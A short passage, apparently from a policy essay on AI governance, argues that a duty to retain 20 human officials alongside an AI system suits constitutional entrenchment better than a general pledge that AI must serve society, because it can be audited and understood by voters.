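The 20 officials would be an obvious target for budget cuts, because in a normal year the system could do their work for almost nothing. If only an ordinary statute protected them, the next majority could repeal it to save money. This duty may therefore be a better candidate for entrenchment than a general statement that AI must serve society. An auditor can count the staff and the cases, and voters can understand what it means if none are left.
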